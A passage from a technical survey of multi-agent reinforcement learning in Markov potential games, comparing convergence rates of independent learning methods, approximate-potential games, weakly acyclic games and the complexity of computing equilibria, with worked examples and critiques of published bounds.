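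| Natural gradient, Sun and colleagues | isolated stationary points, gap tends to δ > 0 | own exact advantages | √n·b²M/((1 − γ)²cδε), after a finite number of rounds |
| Mirror descent with squared distance, Alatur and colleagues | every policy visits every state | own exact Q-values | b²κΣAᵢ/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| Mirror descent with KL divergence, Alatur and colleagues | isolated fixed points | own exact Q-values | √n·b²κ/((1 − γ)⁴cε²) |
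| Nash-CA, Song and colleagues | fixed number of stages | own payoffs from episodes, turns and a comparison of gains | Φ_max/ε switches, Φ_max·H³SΣAᵢ/ε³ episodes |
| Fictitious play, Baudin and Laraki | identical payoffs, every state reachable | others' actions, payoff and transition tables | converges, no rate |
| Gradient rules for average payoffs, Cheng and co-authors | long-run average payoffs | own exact gradient or differential Q-values | order 1/ε² |

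## Learning when each player sees only its own payoffs

Most convergence rates in the last two sections are for players who know their exact gradients or Q-values. A player who sees only the state, its own action and its own payoff has to estimate these from play, which makes learning much slower. Leonardos and colleagues prove that projected gradient needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds with exact gradients, but 1/ε⁶ with gradients estimated from samples. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is a hundred rounds versus a million.

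### Why several learners make sampling harder

A single learner faces a decision process that never changes, so its old observations stay valid. When several players learn at once, each one changes the process that the others face. Suppose player 2 in the battle of the sexes goes to the concert on 80 of the first 100 evenings and on 20 of the next 100. Judging by all 200 evenings, player 1 would expect a payoff of 1 from the concert and 0.5 from the match. But at player 2's recent rate, the concert is worth only 0.4 and the match 0.8.

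Players also cannot choose which state to learn about. If play reaches a state only once in a thousand stages, the other players may have changed their policies between visits, making a player's old estimate for that state out of date.

A third difficulty is that payoff estimates for rarely tried actions vary widely. To estimate an action's payoff without bias, a player can divide the payoff it receives by the probability of choosing that action when it takes the action, and record zero when it doesn't. If the payoff is always 2 and the probability is 0.01, the estimate is 200 in an average of one round out of a hundred and 0 in the rest. These estimates average 2, but their standard deviation is about 20, compared with 2 for an action with a probability of ½.

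Forced exploration keeps actions from becoming too rare. Each player picks an action uniformly at random with a small probability ξ and otherwise follows its policy. Because this exploration never stops, a player can still gain by abandoning it after learning. If the couple have learned to go to the concert but each picks at random 10 per cent of the time, each goes with probability 0.95, and player 1 could gain about 0.09 by always going.

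To deal with the changing environment, players can freeze their policies for a batch of play, so that each faces a fixed decision process while it collects data. They must then all change policies at the same moments. Alternatively, players can update their value estimates much faster than their policies. The other players' policies are then almost stationary while the estimates adjust, so no batches are necessary.

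### Sampled gradients

In the sampled method of Leonardos and colleagues, each player takes a projected gradient step using an estimate from a single run of play, as a lone learner can in a Markov decision process. The average squared size of this estimate is at most of order A²/(ξ(1 − γ)⁴), where A is the largest number of actions any player has. The players explore with probability ξ = ε², so this bound grows as 1/ε² when ε shrinks.

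The power of ε in the result comes from balancing this noise against progress. With step size η, the smallest squared slope of the potential over T rounds is of order

1/(ηT) + η/ε².

The first term comes from the limited range of the potential, and the second comes from the noise. An ε-Nash policy requires a squared slope of order ε², so the step size must be of order ε⁴ and T of order 1/ε⁶.

The constant in the bound is unreliable. It contains the factor (1 − γ)/γ³, which grows without limit as γ approaches 0, even though the game then becomes one-shot and learning is easiest. This factor does not affect the power of ε.

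The guarantee is also weak because it holds only in expectation and, as with exact gradients, only for the best of the T rounds. Leonardos and colleagues extend it to hold with probability 1 − δ, but this multiplies the number of rounds needed by 1/δ⁴, or 100 million for δ = 0.01. They suggest that averaging several runs per round would reduce this to a factor that grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

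### Games with very many states

Keeping a separate estimate for every state doesn't work if play never visits most states twice. Ding and colleagues instead assume that each player's Q-value is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and the player's own action. For a robot, these features might include its battery charge and its distance from a goal. The player then has to learn only d weights, however many states there are.

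All players keep their policies fixed for K runs of play between updates. In each run, a player waits for a random number of stages, records the current state and its own action, and adds up its payoffs over a second random number of stages. Both numbers follow the distribution of game lengths implied by γ, so the recorded states have the discounted distribution of state visits and the total is an unbiased estimate of the Q-value. A run lasts until every player has finished, which takes at least 200 stages on average at γ = 0.99. Each player then fits its weights to its K results by linear regression and takes a projected step using the estimated Q-values, with forced exploration.

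With K runs per update, the regression's mean squared error over the states and actions that occur in play is of order 1/K. For an action with probability ξ, the squared error can be larger by a factor of about 1/ξ. Exploration adds an error of order ξ. The total error is smallest when ξ is of order K^(−1/3), and it is then of the same order, so an error of ε takes about 1/ε³ runs per update. With the larger of the two step sizes that Ding and colleagues analyse, about 1/ε² updates are enough, for a total of about 1/ε⁵ runs. With the smaller step size, the total is about 1/ε⁷ runs, but the bound depends less on how unevenly play visits the states.

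Dong and colleagues are too strict in objecting that the result does not cover games with an ordinary table of states and actions because the regression requires an invertible matrix of features. With one feature per state and action, the relevant matrix is diagonal with the visit frequencies as its entries, so it is invertible whenever every pair occurs with positive probability. Pairs that never occur do not count towards the error. A more serious limitation is that the Q-values must be exactly linear in the features for every combination of policies, which holds automatically for a table but is hard to justify for a handful of features.

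### Fast values and slow policies

Batches are unnecessary in the method of Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games*. It is an actor-critic method, which means that each player keeps both a policy and a separate estimate q(s, a) of its Q-values. The players do not know the payoffs or transition probabilities, or even that other players exist. After each stage, a player that took action a in state s, earned r and arrived in s′ makes two updates:

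q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + η₁ [r + γ Σ π(b | s′) q(s′, b) − q(s, a)],

π(· | s) ← π(· | s) + η₂ [best(s) − π(· | s)].

The sum runs over the player's own actions b, and best(s) puts probability 1 on the action with the highest estimate in s. All other entries stay the same. Both step sizes shrink as the player visits the state or tries the action more often, but η₂ shrinks faster. If they are 1/n^0.6 and 1/n^0.9 after n visits, the step size for the estimates is about 4 times the policy's after 100 visits and 16 times after 10,000.

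Because the policies change slowly relative to the estimates, the estimates approach the true Q-values. Each player's policy then moves steadily towards its best one-stage deviation. This movement raises the potential unless the players are at a Nash policy, so Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that the policies converge to the set of Nash policies with probability 1. They assume that play can keep returning to every state. Players may use different step sizes, but the ratio between any two players' step sizes must stay within fixed limits. They do not give a convergence rate.

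The theorem is too strong as stated, because it allows any fixed exploration rate between 0 and 1. Each player learns to reply to what the others actually do, including their exploration, but the theorem is about their policies without exploration. Suppose both players in the battle of the sexes explore at a rate of 0.8. Whatever their policies, each then goes to the concert with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Player 1 prefers the concert when player 2 goes there with a probability above ⅓, while player 2 prefers it only when player 1 goes there with a probability above ⅔. Player 1's policy therefore converges to the concert and player 2's to the match, which is not an equilibrium. When the exploration rate is low, the players' behavior stays close to their policies, so the result is best read as convergence to approximate Nash policies.

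Maheshwari and colleagues report that Sayin and co-authors' independent learning rule for zero-sum games uses the opposite order, updating policies quickly and values slowly. A player who sees only its own payoffs cannot tell which kind of game it is in, so a rule that works in both kinds would be useful. Ding and colleagues prove that one gradient rule with slowly changing value estimates finds equilibria both in two-player zero-sum games and in two-player games with identical payoffs. The average gap to equilibrium falls as T^(−1/6). Their analysis leaves out sampling noise and does not cover potential games in which the players' payoffs differ.

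### Reusing old gradients

Dong and colleagues reduce the noise in the gradient estimates by averaging them over time. Each player explores with a small probability and estimates its gradient from a single run, as in the method of Leonardos and colleagues. It then updates a running average d of its estimates, giving weight ρ to the new one. In every state, the player shifts a fraction η of its probability to the action with the largest value in d. This is a version of the Frank–Wolfe method from optimisation. The new policy is a mixture of two valid policies, so it needs no projection.

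Old gradients are useful only if the policies have hardly changed since the player estimated them. Dong and colleagues therefore let η fall as t^(−4/5) and ρ as t^(−8/15), where t is the number of runs so far. After 10,000 runs, ignoring constants, the average of the gradients adjusts about 12 times as fast as the policies. The rule thus also works at two speeds, but it estimates a gradient instead of Q-values.

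The expected Nash regret over T runs is of order T^(4/5), so the average gap is of order T^(−1/5) and finding an ε-Nash policy takes about 1/ε⁵ runs. The method matches the better rate of Ding and colleagues without using linear features or batches. Its bound still depends on the distribution mismatch coefficient, but players can set their step sizes without knowing it. In the method of Leonardos and colleagues, the step size used in the proof depends on this coefficient, which players cannot observe.

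Dong and colleagues also claim that a player who uses the rule does nearly as well as its best fixed policy whatever the others do, with a total regret of order T^(4/5). This claim is less secure, because in the proof they outline for one-shot games, the player's shortfall against the fixed strategy shrinks steadily from round to round, which cannot be true if the other players suddenly change their strategies.

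They tested the method on the congestion game with eight players and facilities A to D, using 150 updates with ten runs of 20 stages each. The method learned the same policy as Leonardos and colleagues' players and settled much faster than sampled projected gradient with a step size of 0.0001. The test used a constant η of 0.1 instead of the shrinking step size in the theorem, and the game is not an exact Markov potential game.

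### High-probability bounds without restarts

Etesami's bounds hold with high probability, whereas a bound on the average over many learning runs can hide a few that go badly. Play continues without restarts. The bounds also cover near-potential games, in which a common function tracks each player's gains to within an error α.

Players use the multiplicative rule of natural gradient, but keep every action's probability at or above a minimum. In the batch version, they leave their policies unchanged until play has visited every state a set number of times. At each visit, a player receives a sample g of its cost. It records g(1/π − 1) for the action it took, where π is that action's probability, and −g for every other action. At the end of the batch, it averages these records, clips each average to [−2, 2], and updates its policy. After T batches, the average Nash gap is of order T^(−1/4),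 up to logarithmic factors.

In the fully online version, the players update after every stage, using one sample and only for the current state. The average gap is of order T^(−2/15), where T is the number of stages. Halving it takes about 180 times as many stages, compared with 32 times for the method of Dong and colleagues.

Some errors remain however long the players learn, the first of which is α. In the general online bound, a further factor multiplies α, but α enters only once if the potential is a discounted sum of some function of states and actions.

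The second is any bias in the samples. An action's advantage includes its effect on future costs, which the current cost does not include. Let δ_P be the largest amount by which one player's change of action can shift the probabilities of the next state. If g is the current cost, and costs lie between 0 and 1, the estimated advantage can be wrong by up to γδ_P/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, this is 0.09 if δ_P is 0.01. In the lamp game, where one player's flip decides the next state, δ_P is 1 and the limit is 9, almost as large as the highest possible total cost of 10.

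A separate term in δ_P remains even if the samples have no bias. It seems to arise from the step that removes the mismatch coefficient. A player's best reply changes how often play visits each state. The earlier proofs bound this change by a ratio of visit frequencies, which can be huge. Etesami instead bounds the difference in visit frequencies by a multiple of γδ_P/(1 − γ), which is small only when no single player has much influence on the state.

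The bounds therefore suit games with many small players. In Etesami's example, job owners choose among machines, each with its own changing state. The remaining errors shrink to zero as the effect of the owners' choices on the machines' states does.

The number of states still matters, even without the coefficient. Etesami assumes that, as long as everyone explores, play has at least some minimum probability of getting from any state to any other within a fixed number of stages. A batch cannot end before play has visited every state, so in a game with a million states each batch lasts at least a million stages.

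### Noisy observations of a private state

All the methods so far require players to see the full state. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* drops this requirement for games that have a fixed number of stages and in which each player's actions affect only its own state. Each player sees only a noisy signal of its own state, such as a robot's imprecise reading of its position.

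A player's best action may depend on everything it has observed and done. With two possible signals and two actions at each stage, there are about 550 billion histories by stage 20. If players use only the last five signals and the four actions between them, there are 512 histories.

This shortcut works under an assumption called filter stability. When two histories that lead to different beliefs about the hidden state are extended by the same action and signal, the distance between the beliefs must fall to at most 1 − ρ times its previous value. With ρ = 0.3, less than 3 per cent of the original difference remains after ten stages, so older observations hardly matter.

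The players' recent histories serve as the states of a new game with no hidden information. This game is nearly a potential game if the original has a potential at every stage, and its approximate equilibria are approximate equilibria of the original. Without communicating, each player estimates a model of its own part of the game while policies are held fixed, then improves its policy in small steps.

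The number of samples is quasi-polynomial, because the required history length grows with the logarithm of 1/ε and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with that length. The number of samples does not grow exponentially with the number of players. The result also requires that play reach the relevant histories often enough, a condition similar to a bounded mismatch coefficient.

The argument requires separate dynamics. A player's signals carry no information about the other players' states, so each player can form its beliefs on its own. The policies also do not depend on past payoffs, which could reveal what the other players are doing.

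### Separate states without a potential

When each player's state evolves separately, players can learn something even if the game has no potential. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) studies players who care about their long-run average payoff. Each player sees its own state exactly but not the others' states, and does not know how its actions affect its own state.

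The method describes a policy by the share of time the player spends taking each action in each state. When the others' shares are fixed, a player's average payoff is linear in these shares but not in the action probabilities. In the fishery, a fisher who makes the heavy catch with probability x whenever the stock is full earns an average of (2 + x)/(1 + x) a year, which is not linear in x. If h is the share of years with a heavy catch and m the share with a moderate one, the average is 3h + 2m. An empty year follows every heavy catch, so m + 2h = 1 and the average is 2 − h, which is linear in h. The stochastic game thus becomes a one-shot game in which the players choose shares.

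The constraint m + 2h = 1 depends on how the stock responds to fishing, which the fisher does not know at first. Each player therefore keeps a set of plausible transition probabilities and updates it only when the number of times it has observed some state-action pair has doubled. A million observations of one pair lead to only about 20 updates. Between updates, the player takes a small step after every stage, using its latest payoff.

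With high probability, the average amount by which any fixed policy would have beaten a player's actual play is of order T^(−1/2). The bound depends on the size of each player's own state space, not the number of joint states. This rate is faster than the others, but it is for reaching an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, not a Nash equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint play from which no player would gain by committing in advance to a fixed policy.

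Such a pattern can depend on coordination. If the couple spend half their evenings together at the concert and half together at the match, each earns 1.5 on average, and neither would do better by always going to one event. But if each independently chose the concert with probability ½, player 1 could gain 0.25 on average by always going there.

Etesami proves convergence to an approximate Nash equilibrium under an extra condition called variational stability, but does not give a rate. This condition roughly requires the players' gradients, taken together, to point towards the equilibrium from everywhere. Games with several separate equilibria, such as the battle of the sexes, do not satisfy it, so the result excludes many potential games. It also covers some games that have no potential.

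### Assumptions and rates

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. All the methods except the last two assume that players see the full state.

| Method | Structure of the game | How players collect data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled projected gradient, Leonardos and colleagues | exact potential | one run per update, with restarts | ε-Nash policy in the best round, in expectation, after 1/ε⁶ runs |
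| Regression on features, Ding and colleagues | exact potential, linear Q-values | many runs with frozen policies, with restarts | average gap of ε, in expectation, after 1/ε⁵ or 1/ε⁷ runs |
| Two-speed actor-critic, Maheshwari and colleagues | exact potential | every stage of one continuing game | convergence with probability 1 if exploration is small, up to a small error, no rate |
| Frank–Wolfe, Dong and colleagues | exact potential | one run per update, with restarts | average gap of T^(−1/5), in expectation |
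| Natural gradient in batches, Etesami | potential up to an error α | frozen policies until play has visited every state | average gap of T^(−1/4) plus fixed errors, with high probability |
| Natural gradient online, Etesami | potential up to an error α | every stage of one continuing game | average gap of T^(−2/15) plus fixed errors, with high probability |
| Short histories, *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* | potential at every stage, separate dynamics, filter stability | frozen policies, noisy signals of own state | ε-Nash policy after a quasi-polynomial number of samples |
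| Time shares, Etesami | separate dynamics, no potential | every stage of one continuing game, own state only | coarse correlated equilibrium at rate T^(−1/2); Nash only under variational stability, no rate |

The rates cannot be used to rank the methods, because T counts runs in some rows and batches or single stages in others, and because a slower method may eventually reach a gap smaller than the fixed errors of the natural gradient methods. According to Dong and colleagues, Song and colleagues proved that finding an ε-Nash policy takes at least on the order of 1/ε² samples. Song and colleagues' own turn-taking method needs 1/ε³. Among methods that find Nash policies in exact potential games without such coordination, the best proven rate is 1/ε⁵, and it is not known how much of the difference is unavoidable.

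## Games that are only approximately potential

Most of the guarantees so far require a potential that matches every player's gains exactly, and few games with a shared state have one. Guo and colleagues measure how far a game is from having a potential, and their guarantees weaken gradually as that distance grows. Etesami's online bounds use the same measure.

### The distance from a potential

Take any function Ψ of the starting state and the players' policies. Its distance from the game is the largest value of

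|Ψ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Ψ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − [Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)]|

over all states, all players and all changes of one player's policy. The number α is the smallest distance that any candidate function attains, and a function that attains it is an α-potential function. A Markov potential game has α = 0.

Four-cycles give a lower limit on α. The changes in Ψ around a cycle sum to zero, so if the players' gains sum to C, at least one of the four errors is |C|/4 or more. In the game where the couple meet again only after a concert, the gains sum to 9 at γ = 0.9, so α is at least 2.25. Subtracting 2.25 from each of the four gains attains this limit for fixed choices. The resulting function is 17.75 when both are at the concert, 4.25 when both are at the match, 5.5 when each is at their own favourite and 0 when each is at the other's. If player 1 leaves the concert to join player 2 at the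 match, player 1 gains 1 but the function falls by 1.25. The function can therefore fall when a player gains less than α, and here the equilibrium at the match is not a local maximum.

In a one-shot game with finitely many joint actions, a finite linear program finds the closest potential. In a stochastic game, policies form a continuum, so a sequence of ever better candidates might have no limit. Guo and colleagues rule this out by considering only functions with fixed bounds and a common limit on how much they change between nearby policies. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, every sequence of such functions has a subsequence that converges uniformly. If two functions differ by at most η everywhere, their distances from the game differ by at most 2η. A sequence of candidates whose distances approach α therefore has a subsequence whose limit has distance exactly α. This shows that every stochastic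 game with finitely many states and actions has an α-potential function Φ.

At a maximum of Φ, no change of one player's policy raises Φ, so no player can gain more than α, and the maximiser is an α-Nash policy. This argument assumes that one profile maximises Φ for every starting state, which need not be true. Without the assumption, we can maximise the average of Φ over a starting distribution μ, and no player can then gain more than α on average. Each player has a best reply that is optimal from every state, so switching to it never gives a negative gain. The gain from state s is therefore at most α/μ(s), or 10α if there are ten equally likely states.

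The guarantee can also be trivial, in that every profile satisfies it. The zero function's distance from the game is the largest gain available to any player, so α is at most that gain, but the two can be equal. *Markov Population Potential Game* notes that α can be arbitrarily large. In the lamp game, the gains around the cycle sum to 72, so α is at least 18. No player can gain more than 18, so α is exactly 18, no function is closer to the game than the zero function, and every profile is an 18-Nash policy.

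### Teams with private interests

In a perturbed Markov team game, player i's payoff is r(s, a) + ξᵢ(s, a), where all players share r and the private term ξᵢ is at most κ in absolute value. Guo and colleagues use the discounted sum of r as the candidate potential function and prove that α ≤ 2κ/(1 − γ)².

A shorter argument gives a tighter bound. The candidate differs from player i's value only by the discounted sum of ξᵢ, which always lies between −κ/(1 − γ) and κ/(1 − γ). This difference can change by at most 2κ/(1 − γ), which is therefore an upper bound on α. For κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bound falls from 20 to 2. If r lies between 0 and 1, its discounted sum at this γ is at most 10, so only the smaller bound is informative. The tighter bound helps explain why Guo and colleagues' numerical estimates of α in a three-player example grew much more slowly with γ than their formula.

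### Congestion with a changing state

In a Markov congestion game, N players each carry 1/N of the total demand and choose sets of resources. A player's payoff is 1/N times the sum of the rewards c(s, w) of the resources it uses, where s is the state and w is the share of players using the resource. These shares also determine the probabilities of the next state. If the shares change by a total of x, the probability of any next state changes by at most ζx, where ζ is a constant.

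The candidate function Ψ is the discounted sum of Rosenthal's potentials for the separate states. As in any game with a potential at every state, it errs only when a player's action changes where play goes next. One player's change of resources moves the shares by an amount of order 1/N, so it has little effect on the next state. Adding up the errors over time, Guo and colleagues obtain

α ≤ 2ζγSE·Ψ_max/(N(1 − γ)),

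where S and E are the numbers of states and resources and Ψ_max is the largest value of Ψ.

The bound shrinks as the number of players grows, but so do the payoffs, which also contain the factor 1/N. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each player uses one resource. Then neither a player's value nor the distance of the zero function exceeds 1/(N(1 − γ)). Since Ψ_max can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), the formula may improve on the zero function only when 2ζγSE is below 1 − γ. With two states, two resources and γ = 0.9, this requires ζ to be below about 0.014. Moving all players from one resource to the other would then change the probability of any next state by less than 3 percentage points. This threshold does not depend on N. A player in a large crowd hardly affects the next state, but Ψ includes the consequences for the whole crowd, which the player ignores. The same term prevented an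 exact potential in the traffic model with many travellers.

### Computing α

For other games, Guo and colleagues bound α numerically. They consider only candidate potential functions that are discounted sums of some function φ(s, a), so the result can be larger than α. For given policies, such a sum is linear in φ, because it weights each φ(s, a) by the expected discounted number of times that the players take joint action a in state s. They then choose φ and a number y to make y as small as possible while no error exceeds y. This is a semi-infinite linear program, because it has finitely many unknowns but one constraint for every possible change of policy.

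Their solver repeatedly draws two random policy profiles and checks the errors between them. If an error exceeds y, the solver adjusts φ and y to reduce the violation, using a penalty that grows over time. Otherwise it lowers y slightly. It converges to a solution with probability 1, but after finitely many draws y may still be too small.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to a version of the eight-player congestion game in which each facility has its own state. The weights of facilities A to D are 1, 2, 4 and 6, and γ is 0.99. A facility becomes congested when more than four players use it, and payoffs there are then 100 lower until at most two players use it. The game has 16 states and 4⁸ joint actions in each, so φ would have more than a million entries. They therefore fixed φ at the stage potentials and adjusted only y, which fell to 0. They suggest that the game may be a Markov potential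 game for some parameters.

The game has no exact potential for these parameters. The same four-cycle rules one out as in the original congestion game, with congestion at D in place of the distancing state. The gains of the players who move are 1,200, 29, 6,912 and −2,300, which sum to 5,841, so α is at least a quarter of that, or about 1,460.

### Learning with an approximate potential

Guo and colleagues analyse the rule of Ding and colleagues, in which all players take projected steps along their own Q-values. In an exact potential game, each round raises the potential Φ by an amount proportional to the squared movement of the policies. With an approximate potential, the rise can be smaller by up to N²α. This bound follows from splitting the change in Φ when all N players move at once into N single-player changes, each with an error of at most α, and N(N − 1)/2 interactions between pairs,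 each with an error of at most 2α. Guo and colleagues' proof reaches the same bound by comparing Φ with one player's value while everyone moves, which is not valid even when α = 0.

They also propose a rule called sequential maximum improvement, which adds a reward for randomness, with weight τ, to the payoffs. In every state s, each player computes the softmax reply, with probabilities proportional to exp(Qᵢ(s, a)/τ), and the improvement it would bring. Only the player with the largest improvement then changes its policy, and only in the state where that improvement occurs. This resembles the turn-taking method of Song and colleagues, except that a player changes its behaviour in one state instead of learning a whole new policy. Since one player moves at a time, the error per round is α instead of N²α. The players must compare their improvements, so they are not independent learners.

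The table gives the bounds on Nash regret after T rounds, without constants. A is the largest number of actions, R is the range of Φ, D and κ are the mismatch coefficients from Ding and colleagues' analysis, and μ_min is the smallest starting probability of any state.

| Rule | Bound on Nash regret |
|---|---|
| Projected steps, step size depends on T and α | √(κNA)/(1 − γ)^(9/4) × (R/T + N²α)^(1/4) |
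| Projected steps, step size independent of T | √(NA)·min(D, S)²/(1 − γ)³ × (R/T + N²α)^(1/2) |
| Sequential maximum improvement | N^(3/4)·√A·log A/((1 − γ)^(5/2)·√μ_min) × the larger of (R/T + α)^(1/2) and (R/T + α)^(1/4) |

The bounds do not fall below order √α or α^(1/4) however long the players learn, whereas the maximiser of Φ is an α-Nash policy. The roots appear because a round raises Φ by an amount proportional to the square of the available gain, so the error can cancel all progress once that square is about as small as α.

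The bounds have high floors. With two players, two actions, D = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound for a fixed step size tends to 4,000√α, even leaving out its constant factor. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no player can gain more than 10 by deviating, so the bound is informative only when α is below about 0.000006. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be loose, and the regret they measured in experiments was far below them.

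They tested both rules on the congestion game, estimating Q-values from batches of ten runs of 20 stages. When only D was congested, two players went to D, few enough to clear it, and four went to C, just within its limit. They also tested a team game in which 16 players vote on a project that needs eight approvals. Each player earns 1 if it passes, plus private terms that favour approving or disapproving. While excitement about the project was high, almost all players learned to approve. This fits an equilibrium, because only player 16's private terms favour disapproving in that state.

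The projected rule settled faster in the team game, and sequential maximum improvement settled faster in the congestion game. The experiments measured progress by the distance to the final policy, which shows that learning settled but not that it reached an equilibrium. The team game is also further from common interest than its parameter κ = 0.1 suggests, because Player 1's private term can reach 10κ = 1, as much as the shared reward. The theory's bound on α therefore has to use 1 instead of 0.1.

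### Weakly acyclic games

Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, relax the potential condition in a different way, to weak acyclicity. In a strict best-reply path, one player at a time switches to a deterministic policy that is optimal against the others' current policies and strictly better than the player's old one from at least one state. A game is weakly acyclic if every deterministic profile has such a path to an equilibrium, even if other paths cycle.

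*Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) lists Markov potential games with finitely many states as a special case of weakly acyclic games. The game with the room has no exact potential, and its α is at least 2.25, but it is weakly acyclic. Only player 1 can strictly gain by changing policy, by entering while player 2 plays left, and the result is an equilibrium. The lamp game is not weakly acyclic because it has no deterministic equilibrium.

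If all players switched to best replies at once, they could cycle forever. To avoid this, in Arslan and Yüksel's process a player who is not already playing a best reply keeps its policy with some probability and otherwise picks one of its best replies at random. From any profile, there is a positive chance that the right players move in the right order along a path to an equilibrium, where everyone then stays. Play therefore reaches an equilibrium in finitely many steps with probability 1, but this may take a long time. With eight players, a path of five moves, one best reply per move and a probability of ½ of staying put, the proof gives a lower bound of only 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, on the chance that play follows the path.

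Players who see only the state and their own payoffs can approximate this process with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, assuming optimal play afterwards. As in the batch methods, they keep their policies fixed during long exploration phases, apart from occasional random actions. At the end of a phase, each player checks whether its policy is nearly optimal according to its estimates and, if not, may switch. If random actions are rare enough and the tolerance for "nearly optimal" is small enough, the probability that the players are at an equilibrium approaches 1 as the phases grow longer. How rare and how small they must be depends on the game, which the players do not know, and all players must start and end their phases together.

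Arslan and Yüksel tested the method on the prisoner's dilemma with a noisy signal of past cooperation, which here is wrong 30 per cent of the time. From every starting profile, a path leads either to the equilibrium in which both players always defect or to the one in which they cooperate after a good signal. The players were at an equilibrium 26 per cent of the time with phases of 10 stages, 93 per cent with 100 stages and over 99 per cent with 1,000, averaged over the 16 starting profiles and 1,000 updates from each.

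Weak acyclicity leads to exact equilibria and depends only on which policies are best replies, not on how closely one function tracks the gains. But there is no measure of how close a game comes to having this property, and Guo and colleagues say that determining whether a given game is weakly acyclic is an open problem. We can list every best reply in a small game, but a game with two players, ten states and three actions per player in each state already has about 3.5 billion deterministic policy profiles.

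### Asymmetric second derivatives

An exact potential requires the players' values to have equal cross-derivatives. Guo, Li and Zhang (2024), in *An α-potential game framework for N-player dynamic games*, turn the size of any inequality into a bound on α. Their framework covers continuous time and states, where a linear program over states and actions is not available. Starting from a fixed profile z, they move all players towards a profile a at the same pace and add up each player's own marginal gains on the way:

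Φ(a) = ∫₀¹ Σⱼ ∂ⱼVⱼ(z + r(a − z)) · (aⱼ − zⱼ) dr.

If ∂ᵢ∂ⱼVᵢ = ∂ᵢ∂ⱼVⱼ for all players i and j, this function is an exact potential. Otherwise α is at most 4 times the largest value, over all players i and profiles, of the sum over j of |∂ᵢ∂ⱼVᵢ − ∂ᵢ∂ⱼVⱼ|, where the derivatives also account for how far the players can move. *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (Hao and Shi, 2026) gives the bound with a factor of 2 instead of 4, or 1 if the players are allowed to do nothing.

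The bound is loose when the asymmetry is concentrated in a small region. In the couple's game at γ = 0.9, the cross-derivatives differ by about 1.5 when both players choose at random with equal odds, but by 1,890 when both always go to the concert. Even with a factor of 1, the bound is at least 1,890, while the zero function has a distance of 20.

The approximation works better when each player has little influence on the others. In one class of games, the players choose controls that may respond to random events but not to the other players' behaviour. Each player's cost is the sum of a common cost, a cost of its own control, and a term that depends only on the distribution of all players' states and controls. When one player changes its control, the common cost plus all the control costs changes by the same amount as that player's cost, except for the change in the distribution term. One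 player among N changes the distribution by an amount of order 1/N, so α is of order 1/N, even if the players' costs and dynamics differ. Road traffic does not fit this class, because a driver's cost depends on the driver's own road as well as the overall distribution.

Guo, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Limit Theory for N-Player α-Potential Games*, study games in which each player's state responds only to its own control and to random noise. They prove that α tends to zero as the number of players grows if and only if the limiting costs satisfy the symmetry condition for a potential. Adding players is therefore not always enough to bring α to zero. Some games have no exact potential with finitely many players but have one in the limit.

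Hao and Shi apply the framework to linear-quadratic games in which every player's control affects the shared state, a class where exact potentials are rare. Their upper bound on α depends on the game's coefficients and on how large the controls may be. The α-potential function here tracks costs, and minimising it is an ordinary linear-quadratic control problem for a single decision-maker. The solution is an α-Nash equilibrium among controls that do not react to the other players.

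## How hard the equilibria are to find, and how good they are

The learning rules of the last four sections find approximate equilibria in potential games and in games close to them. Their bounds grow as a power of 1/ε and do not extend to stochastic games in general. Complexity theory explains both limits. It studies whether any algorithm can solve a problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows at most as a fixed power of the length of the problem's description.

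### Three classes of search problems

Every finite game has an equilibrium, so finding one is a search problem that always has a solution. Deng, Mguni and colleagues (2021) explain in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* that such problems are very unlikely to be NP-hard, because NP would then equal co-NP, and most computer scientists believe the two classes are different. Computer scientists instead group these problems by the argument that guarantees a solution.

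The class PPAD is defined by a problem about paths. A network has 2ⁿ points, and a short program computes the point before and the point after any given one. Each point has at most one of each, so the network consists of separate paths and loops. A point with a successor but no predecessor starts a path, which must end somewhere. Given one such point, the problem is to find another point that starts or ends a path. Following the path from the known point always works, but with n = 100 it may take 10³⁰ steps. Brouwer's theorem, and therefore Nash's, can be proved by this argument.

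The class PLS (polynomial local search) covers problems in which each candidate solution has a score and a list of neighbours, and the goal is to find a candidate that no neighbour beats. Repeatedly moving to a better neighbour always finds one eventually, but it may take exponentially many steps. Players in a potential game carry out this kind of search when they take turns improving their own payoffs.

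In 2011, Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou introduced a third class, CLS (continuous local search), which contains problems such as finding a point where a smooth function is flat. Fearnley and co-authors later proved that CLS consists of exactly the problems that belong to both PPAD and PLS. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it. A polynomial-time algorithm for one complete problem would therefore give polynomial-time algorithms for the whole class. Nobody has found such an algorithm for any of the three classes.

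### General stochastic games

An approximate Markov perfect equilibrium is a profile of stationary policies that is approximately a Nash policy from every starting state. Deng and colleagues prove that finding one is PPAD-complete. The problem is PPAD-hard because a stochastic game with one state and γ = 0 is a one-shot game, for which finding a Nash equilibrium is already PPAD-complete.

The harder part was to show that adding states does not make the problem worse, since the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Deng and colleagues apply Nash's rule in every state, as in the proof of Fink's theorem. They show that a small change in the policies changes the rule's output by at most a moderate multiple of that change, and that a profile that the rule moves by only about ε², up to a polynomial factor, is an ε-equilibrium. Finding such a near-fixed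 point is a PPAD problem.

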